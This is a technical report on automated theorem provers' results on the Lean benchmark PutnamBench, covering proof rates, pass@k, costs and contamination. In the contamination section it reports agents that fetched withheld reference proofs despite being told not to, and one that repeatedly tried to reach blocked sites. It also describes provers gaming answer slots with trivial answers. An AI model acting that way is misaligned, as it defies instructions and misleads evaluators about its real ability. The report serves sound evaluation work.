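# Proof rates of automated theorem provers on PutnamBench, and what they imply for checking machine-written mathematics

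## What is a formal proof, and what does PutnamBench ask of a machine?

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in a language so exact that software can check every step. A prover is a program that searches for such proofs. PutnamBench, one of the standard tests for provers, restates in formal languages several hundred problems from the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, the leading contest for undergraduates in North America. *PUTNAMBENCH* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test and reported that the methods of the time could prove only a handful of the problems. By August 2026, one system had proved all 672 problems in the Lean version, according to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026).

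These proof rates matter outside contests because language models now produce mathematics that needs checking. A grader decides whether a piece of generated mathematics counts as correct, and it can be a person, a model, or possibly a prover. Judging whether a prover can do that job depends a good deal on knowing what a score on a test like PutnamBench measures.

### Lean, its kernel and its library

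Lean is a programming language in which one can also state and prove theorems. Leonardo de Moura released it in 2013, after older systems of the same kind such as Isabelle and Coq (now Rocq). The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains Lean's appeal to mathematicians in terms of trust. Nobody can personally verify every result they build on, so people rely on authors and journals they know, and a machine-checked proof reduces the need for that.

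*Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) teaches beginners to work in a fixed order. One imports the necessary definitions and theorems from a library, writes the statement, writes a proof, and then has Lean check it. The statement is a claim in which every object has a type, such as integer, real number, or function from reals to reals. The proof is ultimately a very long expression, called a term, that spells out each inference in Lean's core logic. Hardly anyone writes terms by hand. People and models instead write tactics, short commands that do things like introduce the variables or finish a step by linear arithmetic. Each tactic is a small program that builds its piece of the term. Lean keeps a list of goals still to be proved. A tactic closes a goal or replaces it with others, and the proof is complete when the list is empty.

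The kernel is the small part of Lean that checks the finished term, and according to the Lean reference manual it does nothing else. A bug in a tactic can make a proof fail, but it cannot get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produced. *Type Checking in Lean 4* accordingly classes tactics as untrusted code. Users also don't need to trust a language model that writes tactics, however erratic its output, to know whether the proof holds. The kernel cannot determine whether the formal statement is the one its writer intended, as the manual's chapter on validating proofs notes.

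Mathlib is the shared library on which most Lean proofs build. According to Rothgang, in August 2026 it contained 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them automatically generated, from 770 contributors. Its gaps also matter. When PutnamBench appeared in July 2024, the first problem that the Lean developer Eric Wieser opened involved the area of a triangle, and Mathlib had no theorem for it.

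In Lean, a writer who has a statement but no proof yet puts `sorry` where the proof should go. Lean then processes the file with a warning and records the missing proof as an axiom, a statement assumed without proof. The command `#print axioms` reveals the gap, because it lists every axiom that a theorem rests on, directly or through other theorems. A finished proof should rest on none beyond the three standard axioms of Lean's logic. Each Lean problem in PutnamBench is a statement followed by `sorry`, which the prover must replace with a proof.

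### Putnam 1988 B1, line by line

Problem B1 of the 1988 contest concerns composite numbers, which are products ab of two integers that are each at least 2. Contestants had to show that every such number equals xy + xz + yz + 1 for some positive integers x, y and z. For example, 6 is 1·2 + 1·1 + 2·1 + 1.

The trick is to set z = 1. The expression becomes xy + x + y + 1, which factors as (x + 1)(y + 1). So x = a − 1 and y = b − 1 give exactly ab, and both are positive because a and b are at least 2. Here is the whole thing in Lean, with a proof that OpenAI's GPT-4o found:

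| Lean | What it does |
|---|---|
| `theorem putnam_1988_b1 :` | Names the theorem. |
| `∀ a ≥ 2, ∀ b ≥ 2,` | For all integers a and b that are at least 2, |
| `∃ x y z : ℤ,` | there exist integers x, y, z (ℤ is the type of integers) |
| `x > 0 ∧ y > 0 ∧ z > 0 ∧` | which are all positive and |
| `a*b = x*y + x*z + y*z + 1` | satisfy the equation. |
| `:= by` | Ends the statement and opens a proof by tactics. |
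| `intro a ha b hb` | Takes an arbitrary a and b, and labels the assumptions a ≥ 2 and b ≥ 2 as `ha` and `hb`. |
| `use a - 1, b - 1, 1` | Supplies the values of x, y and z. |
| `constructor` | Splits "x > 0, and the rest" into two goals. |
| `linarith` | Proves a − 1 > 0 from `ha` by linear arithmetic. |
| `constructor`, then `linarith` | Splits again and proves b − 1 > 0. |
| `constructor`, then `linarith` | Splits again and proves 1 > 0. |
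| `ring` | Multiplies out both sides of the remaining equation and confirms that they agree. |

Only the `use` line requires an idea, and the steps after it are routine. COPRA, an early system that had GPT-4 propose one proof step at a time, first tried 1, 1 and ab − 1 on the Coq version of the problem, which make the right-hand side 2ab. COPRA got stuck, backtracked, and found the correct values. Tsoukalas and colleagues count the problem among the easiest ever set in the competition.

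Knowing the substitution is still not enough to produce a formal proof. Tsoukalas announced *PutnamBench* (2024) to Lean users in a forum thread, where he later posted four failed proofs of 1988 B1 from March 2025. Each came from a single attempt by a different general language model, and all four models had a substitution that works.

OpenAI's o3-mini wrote `use x, use y, use z` where Lean 4 requires `use x, y, z`. It then tried to break up the conjunction with `split`, the Lean 3 command, instead of `constructor`, the Lean 4 one. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote the `use` line correctly but also failed on `split`. Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, dates Mathlib's move from Lean 3 to Lean 4 to July 2023 and the official release of Lean 4.0 to that September, so the models' training text presumably contained plenty of Lean 3. GPT-4 had also mixed the two versions, even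 when prompted not to.

DeepSeek R1 made a subtler mistake. It wrote `intro a` and then `intro b`, but the assumption a ≥ 2 comes right after a in the statement, so Lean gave the name b to that assumption and the model never introduced the second number. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through all three positivity goals but failed on the final equation. Its algebra was correct. However, it calculated from the long expression to ab, while the goal has ab on the left, and its later lines lacked the underscore that Lean 4 requires at the start of a continued calculation. A mathematician would see the solution in each of these four attempts. When another forum user gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet access to Lean's error messages, the model produced a proof that compiled.

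Tsoukalas first reported that none of the four models had proved any problem in the benchmark. At the end of March he found a bug in the evaluation code that had marked a few correct proofs as wrong, and he raised the scores of R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to one problem each. A proof rate therefore depends on the evaluation code as well as the kernel, which was not at fault here.

Some rejected proofs are mathematically wrong. Problem A1 of 2001 concerns an operation with (a ∗ b) ∗ a = b for all a and b, and GPT-4 tried to prove a ∗ (b ∗ a) = b by moving the brackets. That step is invalid because the operation need not be associative, and Lean rejected it. A simple count of failures does not distinguish this error from a misplaced `split`.

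### How the problems got into Lean

The Putnam competition has two three-hour sessions of six problems each, A1 to A6 and B1 to B6, roughly in order of difficulty. *PutnamBench*, the University of Texas at Austin's project page, gives the typical median score as zero out of 120 points. Two doctoral students and five undergraduates spent several months writing formal statements by hand for problems from the contests from 1962 onward. Each statement took about 25 minutes on average to write in one language, and a second person then spent about ten minutes checking it. They wrote the Lean versions first, then Isabelle, then Coq, and ended with 640 problems each in Lean and Isabelle and 412 in Coq, a total of 1,692 statements.

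Only the Lean set has grown much since. It had 657 problems in March 2025, after volunteers added the 2024 contest, and 660 when *Ax-Prover* (2025) used it that October. It now has 672, including problems from 2025, bringing the total across the three languages to 1,724. Scores from different years therefore have slightly different denominators, but the effect is small compared with the differences between provers.

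PutnamBench leans toward problems that the libraries could express. Of the original 640 problems, Tsoukalas and colleagues classed 253 as algebra and 226 as analysis, but only 68 as geometry and nine as probability (a problem can belong to several categories). They left out many geometry problems because Mathlib lacked the definitions to state them. A high score on PutnamBench is therefore weak evidence that a prover is good at geometry.

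Tsoukalas and colleagues published no formal proofs with the statements, not even the few that their own experiments found, because language models learn from text on the internet and can repeat answers they have seen. They had searched the formal libraries for earlier versions of the problems and found none. Withholding proofs gives only partial protection, as they acknowledge, because written solutions to Putnam problems fill several books, and a model can carry over ideas from those. It also makes the statements harder to check. Joseph Myers, a contributor to the forum thread, observed that it is hard to be confident in a formal statement until somebody has formalized a solution to it, and some of the benchmark's statements did need correction.

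### Problems that ask for an answer

About 60% of Putnam problems require an answer as well as a proof. Problem B5 of 2008, for example, is to find all continuously differentiable functions that send every rational number to a rational number with the same denominator. A theorem must state a claim, so "find all functions" has to be reworded before it can be formalized. Older benchmarks wrote the answer into such problems, so the task here would be to prove that the functions are x + n and −x + n for integers n. Tsoukalas and colleagues objected that finding the answer can be most of the difficulty, so they put it in a separate definition that the theorem refers to. One can then give a prover the correct answer and ask only for the proof, or leave the answer blank and ask for both.

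In practice, almost all evaluations give the prover the answer when a problem asks for one. In *Formally Solving Answer-Construction Problems in Lean*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2025) counted 33 evaluations on the public leaderboard that supplied the answer and two that did not, so headline rates on PutnamBench are nearly always for this reduced task. They also found that 346 of the 672 Lean problems, just over half, ask for an answer.

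It is unclear how much the reduction helps. When Sun and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for answers alone, it got 290 of the 346 right. Given four attempts to produce both an answer and a formal proof, it solved eight, so finding the answer was clearly not the obstacle for that model with that many attempts. The model may have recalled some of the 290 answers, since nearly all of these contests took place before its training data ends, but it would still have to write the proofs.

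When a problem leaves its answer blank, a prover can sometimes fill in one that makes the theorem trivial, a difficulty Adam Topaz raised on the forum within an hour of the announcement. Problem A3 of 2020 defines a sequence by repeated sines and asks whether the sum of its squares converges. The Lean theorem has the form "the sum converges if and only if S", where S is the answer, and the correct value of S is False. A prover that may choose S freely can set it to "the sum converges". The theorem then reads "the sum converges if and only if the sum converges", which can be proved in one step but doesn't answer the question.

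Restricting S to the two truth values does not close the loophole. Lean's classical logic can turn any proposition into a truth value without anyone knowing which one it is, and Topaz posted a short file that "settled" the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem at the time, this way. Mario Carneiro replied that the answer must be literally the word True or the word False. No Lean theorem of this form can express that condition, because it concerns how the answer is written, so a separate program has to inspect the expression.

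Such a program is easy to write for yes-or-no questions. For numbers, sets and functions, someone must first decide what counts as an explicit answer, and Tsoukalas said in the thread that his team had not tried to define this in general. Sun and colleagues listed the constants and operations that an answer may contain for each problem, and rejected every answer that used anything else. In one of their examples, from a high-school contest, the task is to find the smallest possible length of a side. They accept 245 but reject "the least element of the set of possible lengths", although Lean accepts a proof that this answer is correct.

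GPT-5.4 solved its eight problems with the check and would have been credited with 134 more without it. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model trained specifically to write Lean proofs, had seven genuine solutions but would have had 106 apparent ones without the check. The kernel was correct in every case, because all the theorems were true.

When the evaluator fills in the correct answer, this difficulty disappears. Problem A3 of 2020 becomes "the sum converges if and only if False", which means that it diverges, and there is nothing left to choose. Every statement in PutnamBench is therefore meant to be true, and GPT-4 was even told in its prompt that it could assume the theorem was provable. A prover that fails on a problem has missed a proof that should exist, unless the statement contains an error. The benchmark does not test how a prover handles false claims, which anyone who grades new mathematics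 will often meet.

### Proof rate and pass@k

A prover's proof rate is the share of a benchmark's formal statements for which, within a stated budget, it found a proof that Lean accepts. The most common kind of budget is a number of attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k independent attempts solves.

Suppose a prover solves a given problem with probability p on each attempt. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

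$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%), at least one of a hundred attempts will succeed 63% of the time. With a thousand attempts, success is almost certain. Repetition is a good strategy here because Lean's kernel rejects incorrect proofs, so ninety-nine bad attempts do no harm if the hundredth is correct.

Nobody knows p, so evaluators have to estimate. The standard method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who tested models that write computer programs. For each problem they drew n samples, with n at least as large as k, counted the number c that were correct, and computed

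$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible k-sample selections that contain no correct sample. If one of ten samples is correct, half of all selections of five miss it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 0.5. The simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives 0.41 when p is the observed success rate of 0.1. Chen and colleagues showed that this formula is biased. Its estimates are too low on average because the curve flattens as p grows, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. The final score is the average of the estimates over all problems. Chen and colleagues' model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the test problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred, so a solve rate means very little unless k is also reported.

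Many prover evaluations draw exactly k samples per problem, so the estimator only records whether any sample succeeded. In March 2025, Tsoukalas listed a prover with eight problems at pass@4096, meaning that at least one of 4,096 attempts worked on each of those eight problems. This kind of count is noisy for problems that the prover solves about once in several thousand tries.

A benchmark's pass@k cannot be computed from its average success rate either. If a prover has a 0.2 probability of solving each problem in half the benchmark and no chance on the rest, its average success rate is 0.1. With that average, the formula gives 97% at 32 attempts, but the true figure is just under 50%, and more attempts cannot raise it above 50%.

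These calculations assume that attempts are independent and comparable. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) names independence as one of the estimator's two critical assumptions, along with a reasonably large n relative to k. Attempts also vary in how much work they involve. In the first PutnamBench experiments, GPT-4 had ten attempts at writing a complete proof, while COPRA had one attempt that could include 60 queries to the same model. An agent is a system in which a model works in many steps and revises its proof after reading Lean's error messages. Its second draft depends on the errors in its first, so the drafts are not independent samples, and a run with thousands of Lean checks may still count as pass@1. For agents, a limit in dollars, hours or calls to Lean is more informative than k.

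## How many PutnamBench problems can provers solve, and at what cost?

Since August 2026, several agents have proved all 672 Lean problems in PutnamBench, at average costs from $0.17 to $74 per problem. Models that write a whole proof without feedback from Lean have solved far fewer. The strongest of these on record, Pythagoras-Prover, solved 93 problems with 2,048 attempts per problem.

### The scores since 2024

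The table below combines two snapshots of the public leaderboard kept by PutnamBench's maintainers with results that developers published themselves. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard's Lean section as of January 2026, and *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) uses its data from 9 September. Among the developers, Logical Intelligence published results for Aleph Prover. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports on the model of that name, and *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reports on an agent built at Meta. Where the leaderboard gives no date, the table uses the month of the system's paper.

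| Date | System | Solved | Out of | Budget per problem | Reads Lean's errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | GPT-4o | 1 | 640 | 10 attempts | No |
| March 2025 | Self-play Theorem Prover | 8 | 657 | 4,096 attempts | No |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 47 | 672 | 1,024 attempts | No |
| July 2025 | Seed-Prover (ByteDance) | 329 | 672 | "Medium" setting | Yes |
| August 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 | 672 | 184 attempts | Yes, for two rounds of repair |
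| September 2025 | Hilbert (Apple and UC San Diego) | 462 | 660 | Pass@1840 on average | Yes |
| October 2025 | Ax-Prover | 91 | 660 | 1 run, about 100 tool calls | Yes |
| November 2025 | Aleph Prover | 500 | 660 | $100 limit | Yes |
| December 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | 581 | 672 | 10 days of one H20 processor | Yes |
| January 2026 | Aleph Prover | 668 | 672 | Up to $1,400 over three runs | Yes |
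| February 2026 | AxProverBase | 365 | 672 | 1 run of up to 50 rounds | Yes |
| June 2026 | Pythagoras-Prover | 93 | 672 | 2,048 attempts | No |
| July 2026 | Goedel-Architect | 642 | 672 | $5.80 on average | Yes |
| August 2026 | Aleph Prover | 672 | 672 | $74 on average, over four runs | Yes |
| By September 2026 | Humanfia | 672 | 672 | $44.50 on average | Yes |
| By September 2026 | NEAR AI's agent with DeepSeek V4 | 672 | 672 | $0.17 on average | Yes |
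| October 2026 | FORALL-LEAN-AGENT | 672 | 672 | $4.72 on average | Yes |
| October 2026 | h1 with GPT-5.5 | 672 | 672 | $17.86 on average (estimate) | Yes |

The leaderboard shows every entry out of 672 problems, so this report does the same for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Goedel-Prover-V2 and the first Seed-Prover, although the benchmark had at most 660 problems when they ran. Sources also differ slightly. The leaderboard lists 3,200 attempts for the Self-play Theorem Prover, while Tsoukalas posted 4,096, and Leang and colleagues credit Seed-Prover with 331 solved problems instead of 329.

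Much of the spread in scores corresponds to whether the prover sees Lean's error messages (last column). The best score without them rose from 1 to 93 in two years, while the best score with them reached 672. The agents that use these messages also tend to run on much larger models, but size alone does not explain the gap. When Requena and colleagues had several Claude and Gemini models write proofs of 100 PutnamBench problems without feedback, each solved about 5% of them in 20 attempts. Tsoukalas had already predicted in March 2025, when solving eight problems was enough to lead the leaderboard, that an agent able to revise its proofs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet could take first place.

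Leang and colleagues call their 93 solved problems the strongest open-source result on PutnamBench, but that is true only among models that generate whole proofs. Hilbert, which Requena and colleagues class as open source, had already solved 462. The January snapshot of the leaderboard also omits the simple agents described in G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* (2025). Its best recipe found 213 proofs and all its recipes together found 220, so different recipes missed somewhat different problems.

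All the scores in the table are for the version of the task that supplies the answer. By October 2026 the leaderboard also had a separate Lean track without answers, which *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) cites alongside the main one. Scores for that task are much lower and much rarer. Wizwand's *Automated Theorem Proving on PutnamBench Hard Mode* (2026), a page that collects published scores, lists a system called DAP as having solved 36 problems in April 2026, with 32 attempts per problem. Nineteen of those 36 problems required an answer. Because this is one system on a small budget, it is poor evidence of what the agents with full scores could do on the same track.

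### Aleph Prover's four budgets

Aleph Prover's results show how strongly a score can depend on the spending limit. Logical Intelligence has not released the agent, which it built to prove properties of computer code, but it published a report on each stage of its work on PutnamBench. In each run after the first, the agent attempted only the problems still unsolved, under a new spending limit.

| Limit per problem | On the leaderboard | Problems attempted | Solved in this run | Total so far |
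|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 30 November 2025 | 660 | 500 (76%) | 500 of 660 (75.8%) |
| $300 | 22 December 2025 | 172 | 137 (80%) | 637 of 672 (94.8%) |
| $1,000 | 6 January 2026 | 35 | 31 (89%) | 668 of 672 (99.4%) |
| $500 | 25 August 2026 | 4 | 4 (100%) | 672 of 672 (100%) |

The $300 run covered 172 problems, made up of the 160 left over from the $100 run and the 12 from the 2025 contest, which had just taken place.

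The company published successive proof rates of 76%, 95% and 99% for Aleph. The last two are cumulative, and the leaderboard labels them as such, with limits of $400 and $1,400. Nobody has measured Aleph's proof rate on the whole benchmark with a single limit of $300 or $1,000.

The runs in the table differ in more than cost, so they don't show how one prover's success depends on spending alone. For the $300 run, Logical Intelligence also switched to more expensive models and restarted every unsolved problem from scratch. The formal statements of 15 of the 137 problems solved in that run, and 12 of the 31 solved in the next, had errors that Aleph found and the benchmark's maintainers corrected.

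The published costs allow an estimate of how much the higher limits mattered. Logical Intelligence counts everything it spent on a problem across all runs, except for attempts made before a correction to the statement. The costs of 19 of the 31 problems solved in the run with the $1,000 limit therefore include $400 each from earlier failures, or $7,600 in total. The company gives the cost of all 31 as $10,833, which leaves about $3,200 for the run itself, or a little over $100 per solved problem. At most ten of the 31 can have cost more than $300 in that run, so at least 21 would have fit under the previous limit. For those problems, the fresh start or the corrected statement must have mattered more than the extra money.

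The hardest problems were still very expensive. The last four cost $4,336 of the final total of $49,713.80, an average of $1,084 each. The last 35, about 5% of the benchmark, accounted for 31% of the total. The cheapest proof cost nine cents. On average, Aleph needed about six hours, 2,538 calls to Lean and 924 lines of code per problem. The slowest proof took almost three days, and proof lengths ranged from 7 to 7,598 lines.

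These figures leave out some spending. For the $100 run, Logical Intelligence reported a total of $11,669.37, or about $23 per solved problem, but this covers only the 500 successes. The 160 failures, at about $100 each, would add about $16,000 and raise the cost per solved problem to about $55. The final average of $73.98 includes failures, but not attempts at the 28 statements that later needed correction. Those attempts cost up to $7,700 more if each ran to its limit. The totals also exclude the work of people at the company who checked every correction by hand.

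The reports for the $300 and $1,000 runs describe the problems as solved "on a single attempt per problem". Aleph started each problem only once per run, but it started the last four problems four times across runs, and each start could include thousands of calls to Lean.

### A full score for 17 cents or 74 dollars

NEAR AI's agent had the cheapest full score in the table, at 17 cents per problem. At that rate, the whole benchmark would cost about $114. Aleph's full score cost about 435 times as much per problem. When Tsoukalas tested single attempts in March 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini proved none of 657 problems, at a cost of about $20, or three cents each.

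The agents ran under different conditions, so these averages do not rank them by efficiency. Aleph had solved all but four problems by early January 2026, with the models available then. The cheaper agents used later models and the corrected statements. Lwin warns that leaderboard totals come from different benchmark versions, models and budgets.

The methods of calculating cost also differ. Lwin's $4.72 covers the agent that writes the proof, a second agent that reviews it, and retries. Moalla and colleagues estimated h1's $17.86 from the providers' list prices and the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) used, including those used in failed attempts. Lwin's comparison also gives $12.60 for AxProverBase, the minimal agent of Requena and colleagues, but that figure is their average over PutnamBench and four other sets of problems.

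By the autumn of 2026, Lwin's agent had achieved a full score on PutnamBench. It used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at a high reasoning setting and cost $3,169 in total. Half of the problems took 27 minutes or less, and the median proof compiled after seven tries. The reviewing agent accepted 662 proofs the first time and the other ten after a revision. Lwin ran the benchmark only once, so the result doesn't show how much the cost or score would vary between runs.

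Comparing provers that use the same model is fairer. Moalla and colleagues report that with DeepSeek V4 Flash, h1 solved 598 problems with one run per problem, at an estimated $1.08 per problem, and Goedel-Architect solved 597 at $1.47 per problem. The conditions still differed, since Goedel-Architect had four runs per problem and started from written proofs.

Moalla and colleagues also plot the number of problems solved against average cost, which is more useful than a single total. For each of many caps on spending per problem, they count the problems solved below the cap and average the cost over all problems, including the failures. With these curves, readers can compare two systems at the same cost. The researchers now regard PutnamBench as mainly a test of efficiency, since the score no longer distinguishes the best agents.

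### Pass@k when problems differ in difficulty

For models that simply try again, the equivalent of a spending curve is pass@k plotted against k. Its shape explains why a rate at 32 attempts cannot be set beside another at 2,048, or converted into it. Suppose the benchmark has N problems and the prover solves problem i with probability pᵢ on each independent attempt. The expected proof rate is then an average over the problems:

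$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

In a made-up benchmark of 100 problems, a prover has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of ten problems, a 1% chance for each of another ten, 0.1% for another ten and 0.01% for another ten. It cannot solve the other 60. The expected numbers of solved problems are as follows.

| Attempts (k) | Ten at 10% | Ten at 1% | Ten at 0.1% | Ten at 0.01% | Sixty at 0% | Total |
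|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 17.4 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 1.0 | 0 | 27.3 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 0 | 36.3 |
| 100,000 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 40.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 40.0 |

From 10 to 10,000 attempts, every tenfold increase adds nine or ten solved problems, so the graph is almost a straight line when k, the number of attempts, is on a logarithmic axis. If a prover has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, it usually needs around 1/p attempts. Ten times as many attempts therefore let it solve the next, harder group of problems, and in this example all the groups are the same size. If the groups differed in size, the line would bend.

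After 10,000 attempts the prover runs out of groups, and the curve flattens at 40. It would eventually flatten even if every problem were solvable, because there are only 100 problems to solve.

Researchers discussed this in the forum thread where Tsoukalas and colleagues announced PutnamBench. Jason Rute, who had worked on a prover called Graph2Tac, had seen a nearly straight line in his own experiments. He suggested comparing provers by the slope of that line and wondered why so few papers plotted it. Will Sawin replied that a straight line would eventually pass 100%, and that a prover with the steeper slope might lose its lead once the curves began to bend. He added that, in general, each additional attempt must raise the success rate, but by less than the one before.

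Geoffrey Irving proposed a curve that respects the ceiling, in which the log-odds of the proof rate r rise in a straight line with the logarithm of k:

$$\log\frac{r}{1-r}=a+b\log k.$$

This approaches 100% without ever passing it, but it is only an approximation. Its upper end would be too high for the prover in the example above, which can never get beyond 40%.

A prover that leads with few attempts can also fall behind with more. Imagine a second prover that has a 50% chance per attempt of solving each of 20 of the 100 problems and no chance of solving the rest. With one attempt per problem, it solves 10 on average, about nine times as many as the first prover. With 100 attempts, it solves 20 and the first prover solves 17.4. With 1,000 attempts, it still solves 20, but the first prover solves 27.3. Knowing only one prover's pass@1 and the other's pass@1000 is therefore not enough to tell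 which is better at either budget.

Pythagoras-Prover has been scored at several numbers of attempts per problem. It is a 32-billion-parameter model that Leang and colleagues trained on Lean proofs, many of them for variations on earlier problems, and it starts every attempt from scratch. It solved 48 of the 672 problems with 32 attempts each, 59 with 64, 88 with 1,024 and 93 with 2,048. The first doubling added 11 problems, the next four added about seven each, and the last added five. If each further doubling added five more, solving the remaining 579 would take another 116 doublings, or more than 10^38 attempts per problem. More sampling from this model will not bring its score close to the agents' scores.

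### An attempt is not a fixed amount of work

Results with the same k can involve very different amounts of computation. In a forum post, Rute (2026) pointed out that Hilbert and Aleph Prover work in similar ways and are both expensive, yet have very different pass@n numbers on the leaderboard. Some developers count every call to a model as an attempt, while others count only complete runs. Moalla and colleagues note that a single attempt, counted as pass@1, may include up to 16 revisions of the proof plan in Goedel-Architect, or 50 rounds of writing and checking in AxProverBase.

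The problem also affects models without an elaborate agent. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86 problems at pass@184, and Pythagoras-Prover solved 88 at pass@1024. Goedel-Prover-V2 had fewer than a fifth as many attempts per problem, but k alone overstates its efficiency because each attempt consists of a proof and two rounds of repair, and the model has to read its previous work in each repair.

Leang and colleagues estimated the difference by counting how often a model looks back at earlier text. For each new token, it takes account of all the tokens before it. With m tokens in the prompt and a tokens in the output, that makes roughly

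$$ma+\frac{a(a+1)}{2}$$

steps. A Pythagoras-Prover attempt has a prompt of 285 tokens and an output of about 18,700, which gives 181 million steps. The three stages of a Goedel-Prover-V2 attempt add up to about 1.06 billion, nearly six times as many. For all attempts on one problem, the totals are 195 billion for Goedel-Prover-V2 and 185 billion for Pythagoras-Prover, so the two scores come from about the same amount of work on this measure. It is an idealized count that ignores the size of the model and the speed of the hardware.

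Counting tokens is better than counting attempts, but it ignores differences in the price of a token. AxProverBase used about 4.2 million tokens per problem. At the length of its average attempt, Pythagoras-Prover produces around 38 million tokens per problem in 2,048 attempts, and it solves a quarter as many problems. But AxProverBase ran on Claude Opus 4.5, whose tokens are far more expensive than those of a model with 32 billion parameters. Prices also vary within a single model. According to Moalla and colleagues, a token of output can cost a hundred times as much as a token that the model has already read and stored. Measuring cost in dollars accounts for these differences, but the dollar cost also falls when a provider cuts its prices, even if the prover hasn't changed.

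### Who checks the entries?

A finished Lean proof is easy to check. The maintainers can compile the submitted files, compare the statements with the originals and list the axioms, all without access to the system that wrote the proof. Logical Intelligence submitted the results of its $300 run to the maintainers on 15 December 2025, and they appeared on the leaderboard a week later. The results of August 2026 appeared on the day of submission. Lwin thanks Tsoukalas for helping to verify and review results.

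Budgets are harder to check than proofs, because a finished proof doesn't show how many attempts failed before it, what they cost or what the system looked up. Tsoukalas and colleagues say on the project page that they include results accompanied by a paper or preprint on the general method, but some entries come with little detail. Requena and colleagues found no public paper or technical report that describes Aleph's design, and Leang and colleagues note that Seed-Prover is closed-source and its computing budget unclear. Readers can reasonably trust the number of problems solved in such entries more than the listed budget.

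Technical errors outside the prover can also lower its score. In Lwin's experiments, which included software proofs as well as PutnamBench, login errors produced 229 failure records for attempts that never reached the model. In another case, missing software made the scoring program reject five valid proofs. Lwin now checks whether a failed run cost any money, since a run that cost nothing cannot have attempted a proof.

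Changes in the number of benchmark problems have a smaller effect. Hilbert's 462 solved problems are 70.0% of 660 but 68.8% of 672. Requena and colleagues give Seed-Prover 1.5's result as 87.9% in one place and as 581 of 672 problems, or 86.5%, in another. The higher percentage fits 580 of 660. Corrections to statements can matter more for a single problem, because an earlier prover may have failed on a false statement that was corrected before later provers were tested.

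### Could the provers have seen the solutions?

Contamination is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. Tsoukalas and colleagues rule out direct contamination on their project page because, they write, nobody has written formal proofs of the problems. That was true in 2024 except for the sample proof of 1988 B1 on the same page. Provers have since written formal proofs of all 672 problems. Once such proofs are public, models trained afterward may have seen them, and leaving them out of the benchmark no longer prevents contamination.

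Written solutions to Putnam problems are public, and some evaluations deliberately let the prover use them. Requena and colleagues gave AxProverBase a web search tool to look for proof strategies. They consider writing Lean code that compiles to be the main difficulty, and they wanted an agent that is useful in practice. But with search available, a success on an old Putnam problem may show that the agent can formalize a known solution rather than find one itself.

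Agents can also obtain solutions they are not allowed to see. Lwin found that some agents' proofs matched the withheld reference proofs almost character for character. The agents had found the references in a copy of the project on the same computer, on the internet, or by searching the file system. Telling the agents not to look was not enough, so Lwin blocked access at the operating-system level and allowed connections only to the model's provider. In one later test on software proofs, a different agent tried to reach public code sites 425 times, across 26 of 86 tasks. The block stopped every request, and it is unknown whether any would have led to a proof.

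Memorization from training is harder to measure, and Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure it for most of the models they used. One indirect test is to change the problems slightly. Leang and colleagues did this with MiniF2F, an older benchmark of mostly high-school competition problems, and all five models they tested did worse on the altered versions. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, for example, fell from 88.1% to 83.6%. Memorization may explain some of the drop, but some of the altered problems may also be harder than the originals.

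Contamination matters when someone uses the score to predict how a prover will do on a theorem that has no written proof. It does not make an accepted proof less valid, because Lean checks the proof the same way whether the model invented it or remembered it.

The best evidence on whether provers rely on memory of published solutions comes from contests held after a model's training. For the 2025 Putnam, Moalla and colleagues chose GPT-5.2 because it predates the problems or their solutions, and h1 used it to prove all 12. *LEAP* (2026) lists several other agents with the same result, while two models without an agent loop solved none in 128 attempts. So memory of published solutions cannot explain the agents' success in general. But 12 problems are a small sample. A prover with a 78% chance of solving each new problem would still solve all 12 about one time in 20.

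## Why do agents prove what single attempts miss?

A model that writes a whole proof in a single attempt has to get every step right. An agent can have Lean check the proof piece by piece, keep the pieces that pass, and then work only on the ones that fail. This explains much of the gap between agents and single attempts on PutnamBench, although the same agent design can do very well with one model and badly with another.

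### From a single draft to a plan with lemmas

In single-attempt proving, when Lean rejects a proof, the next attempt starts from the statement alone, without Lean's error messages or the correct parts of the proof.

An agent usually works in something like the following steps:

1. It drafts a proof in ordinary mathematical prose.
2. It turns the draft into a Lean sketch. The sketch proves the theorem from several lemmas (smaller statements), each with `sorry` in place of a proof.
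3. Lean checks the sketch. If it compiles, the theorem follows from the lemmas, and only they still need proofs.
4. The agent tries to prove each lemma, reads Lean's errors, searches Mathlib for useful theorems, and revises.
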